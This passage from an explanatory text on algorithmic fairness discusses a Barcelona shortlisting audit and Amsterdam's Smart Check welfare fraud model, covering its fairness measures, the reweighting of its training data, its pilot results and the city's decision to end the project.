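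In Barcelona, by contrast, men's lead over women in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have been misleading about the other. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining or correcting the system. Shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, probably because competition for vacancies increased. That doesn't fully explain the smaller gap, since the gap also shrank relative to the overall rate, from about a third of it to about a seventh.

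Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas sells audits, argues for continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but much of the necessary data belongs to the organisations that use the systems. Regular surveys also help with small samples, because the results can be pooled. Surveying 50 members of the group each quarter gives a sample of 200 over a year, which cuts the margin of error from 12.7 points to about 6.4. The pooled figure is slower to reveal a sudden drop, so the town should look at the quarterly figures too.

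### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out much of this procedure on a model called Smart Check, which screened welfare applications and flagged those that officials should investigate. Smart Check did not maximise votes, so it is relevant only to the constraint half of a hybrid objective. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in 2025.

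An earlier Dutch national algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted to do better. Its main aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance must pay it back.

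The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. A high score sent the application to an official for a closer look. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong.

### What the city counted as fair

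Amsterdam decided that its welfare fraud model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this definition of fairness with others, using results from the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
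| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a bias against Dutch ones. The city had a sensible reason for choosing its measure, which was to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but the measure can hide a difference in how often honest applicants are wrongly flagged. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's standard, but an honest Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being wrongly flagged and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

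### The Participation Council's objections

The city consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, from late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that the model treated characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, processed too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and lacked transparency and democratic control. The council estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

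The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. This addressed the complaint about particular variables, but neither reweighting nor a tighter fairness standard could address the objection that the city should not be screening everyone at all. The council could only advise. The city abolished it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the municipality's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), which does not mention Smart Check.

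### Reweighting the training data

The city then ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked staff to re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do, and found bias in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

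To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. The invented numbers below show how the standard formula would reweight 1,000 past investigations.

| Past investigations | Actual number | Number if nationality made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
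| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate facts common among non-Western applicants with a problem. A lower predicted risk helps a group here, unlike in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, where it meant missed illness.

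Reweighting nearly eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city appears to have checked the new model on the same applications that had revealed the bias, which is a weaker test than using new data. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had widened.

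Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by one characteristic would not protect groups defined by a combination of characteristics. The model could still discriminate against migrant women, for example, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to find.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

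| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Dutch |
| Parenthood | Not checked | Parents | Parents |

The model also failed at its main task. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. By contrast, the city says in its overview that the model appeared to perform better and reduced false positives, but it gives no figures. The city calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

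"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the gender result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be about 17%. That 3-point gap would be within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be nearly 7 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

The training data did not resemble the applicants, which was part of the problem. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this mismatch led the city to set the threshold for a flag too low. Raising the threshold could have reduced investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

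### Why the city stopped

Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. City council members agreed the following April. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the MIT Technology Review story, puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

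A test of 1,600 applications could not have provided certainty, and the city did not require certainty from its caseworkers. When it dropped the model, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that returning to that process was also a decision, though the city had not treated it as one. A better test would have judged the model and the caseworkers by the same standard over the same months, but the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

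De Zwart had given the city another reason to stop, one that doesn't depend on certainty. The city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. If Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot, the city investigated more people when it used the model but did not find problems in a noticeably higher share of cases, which would be hard to defend even if the model had treated every group alike.
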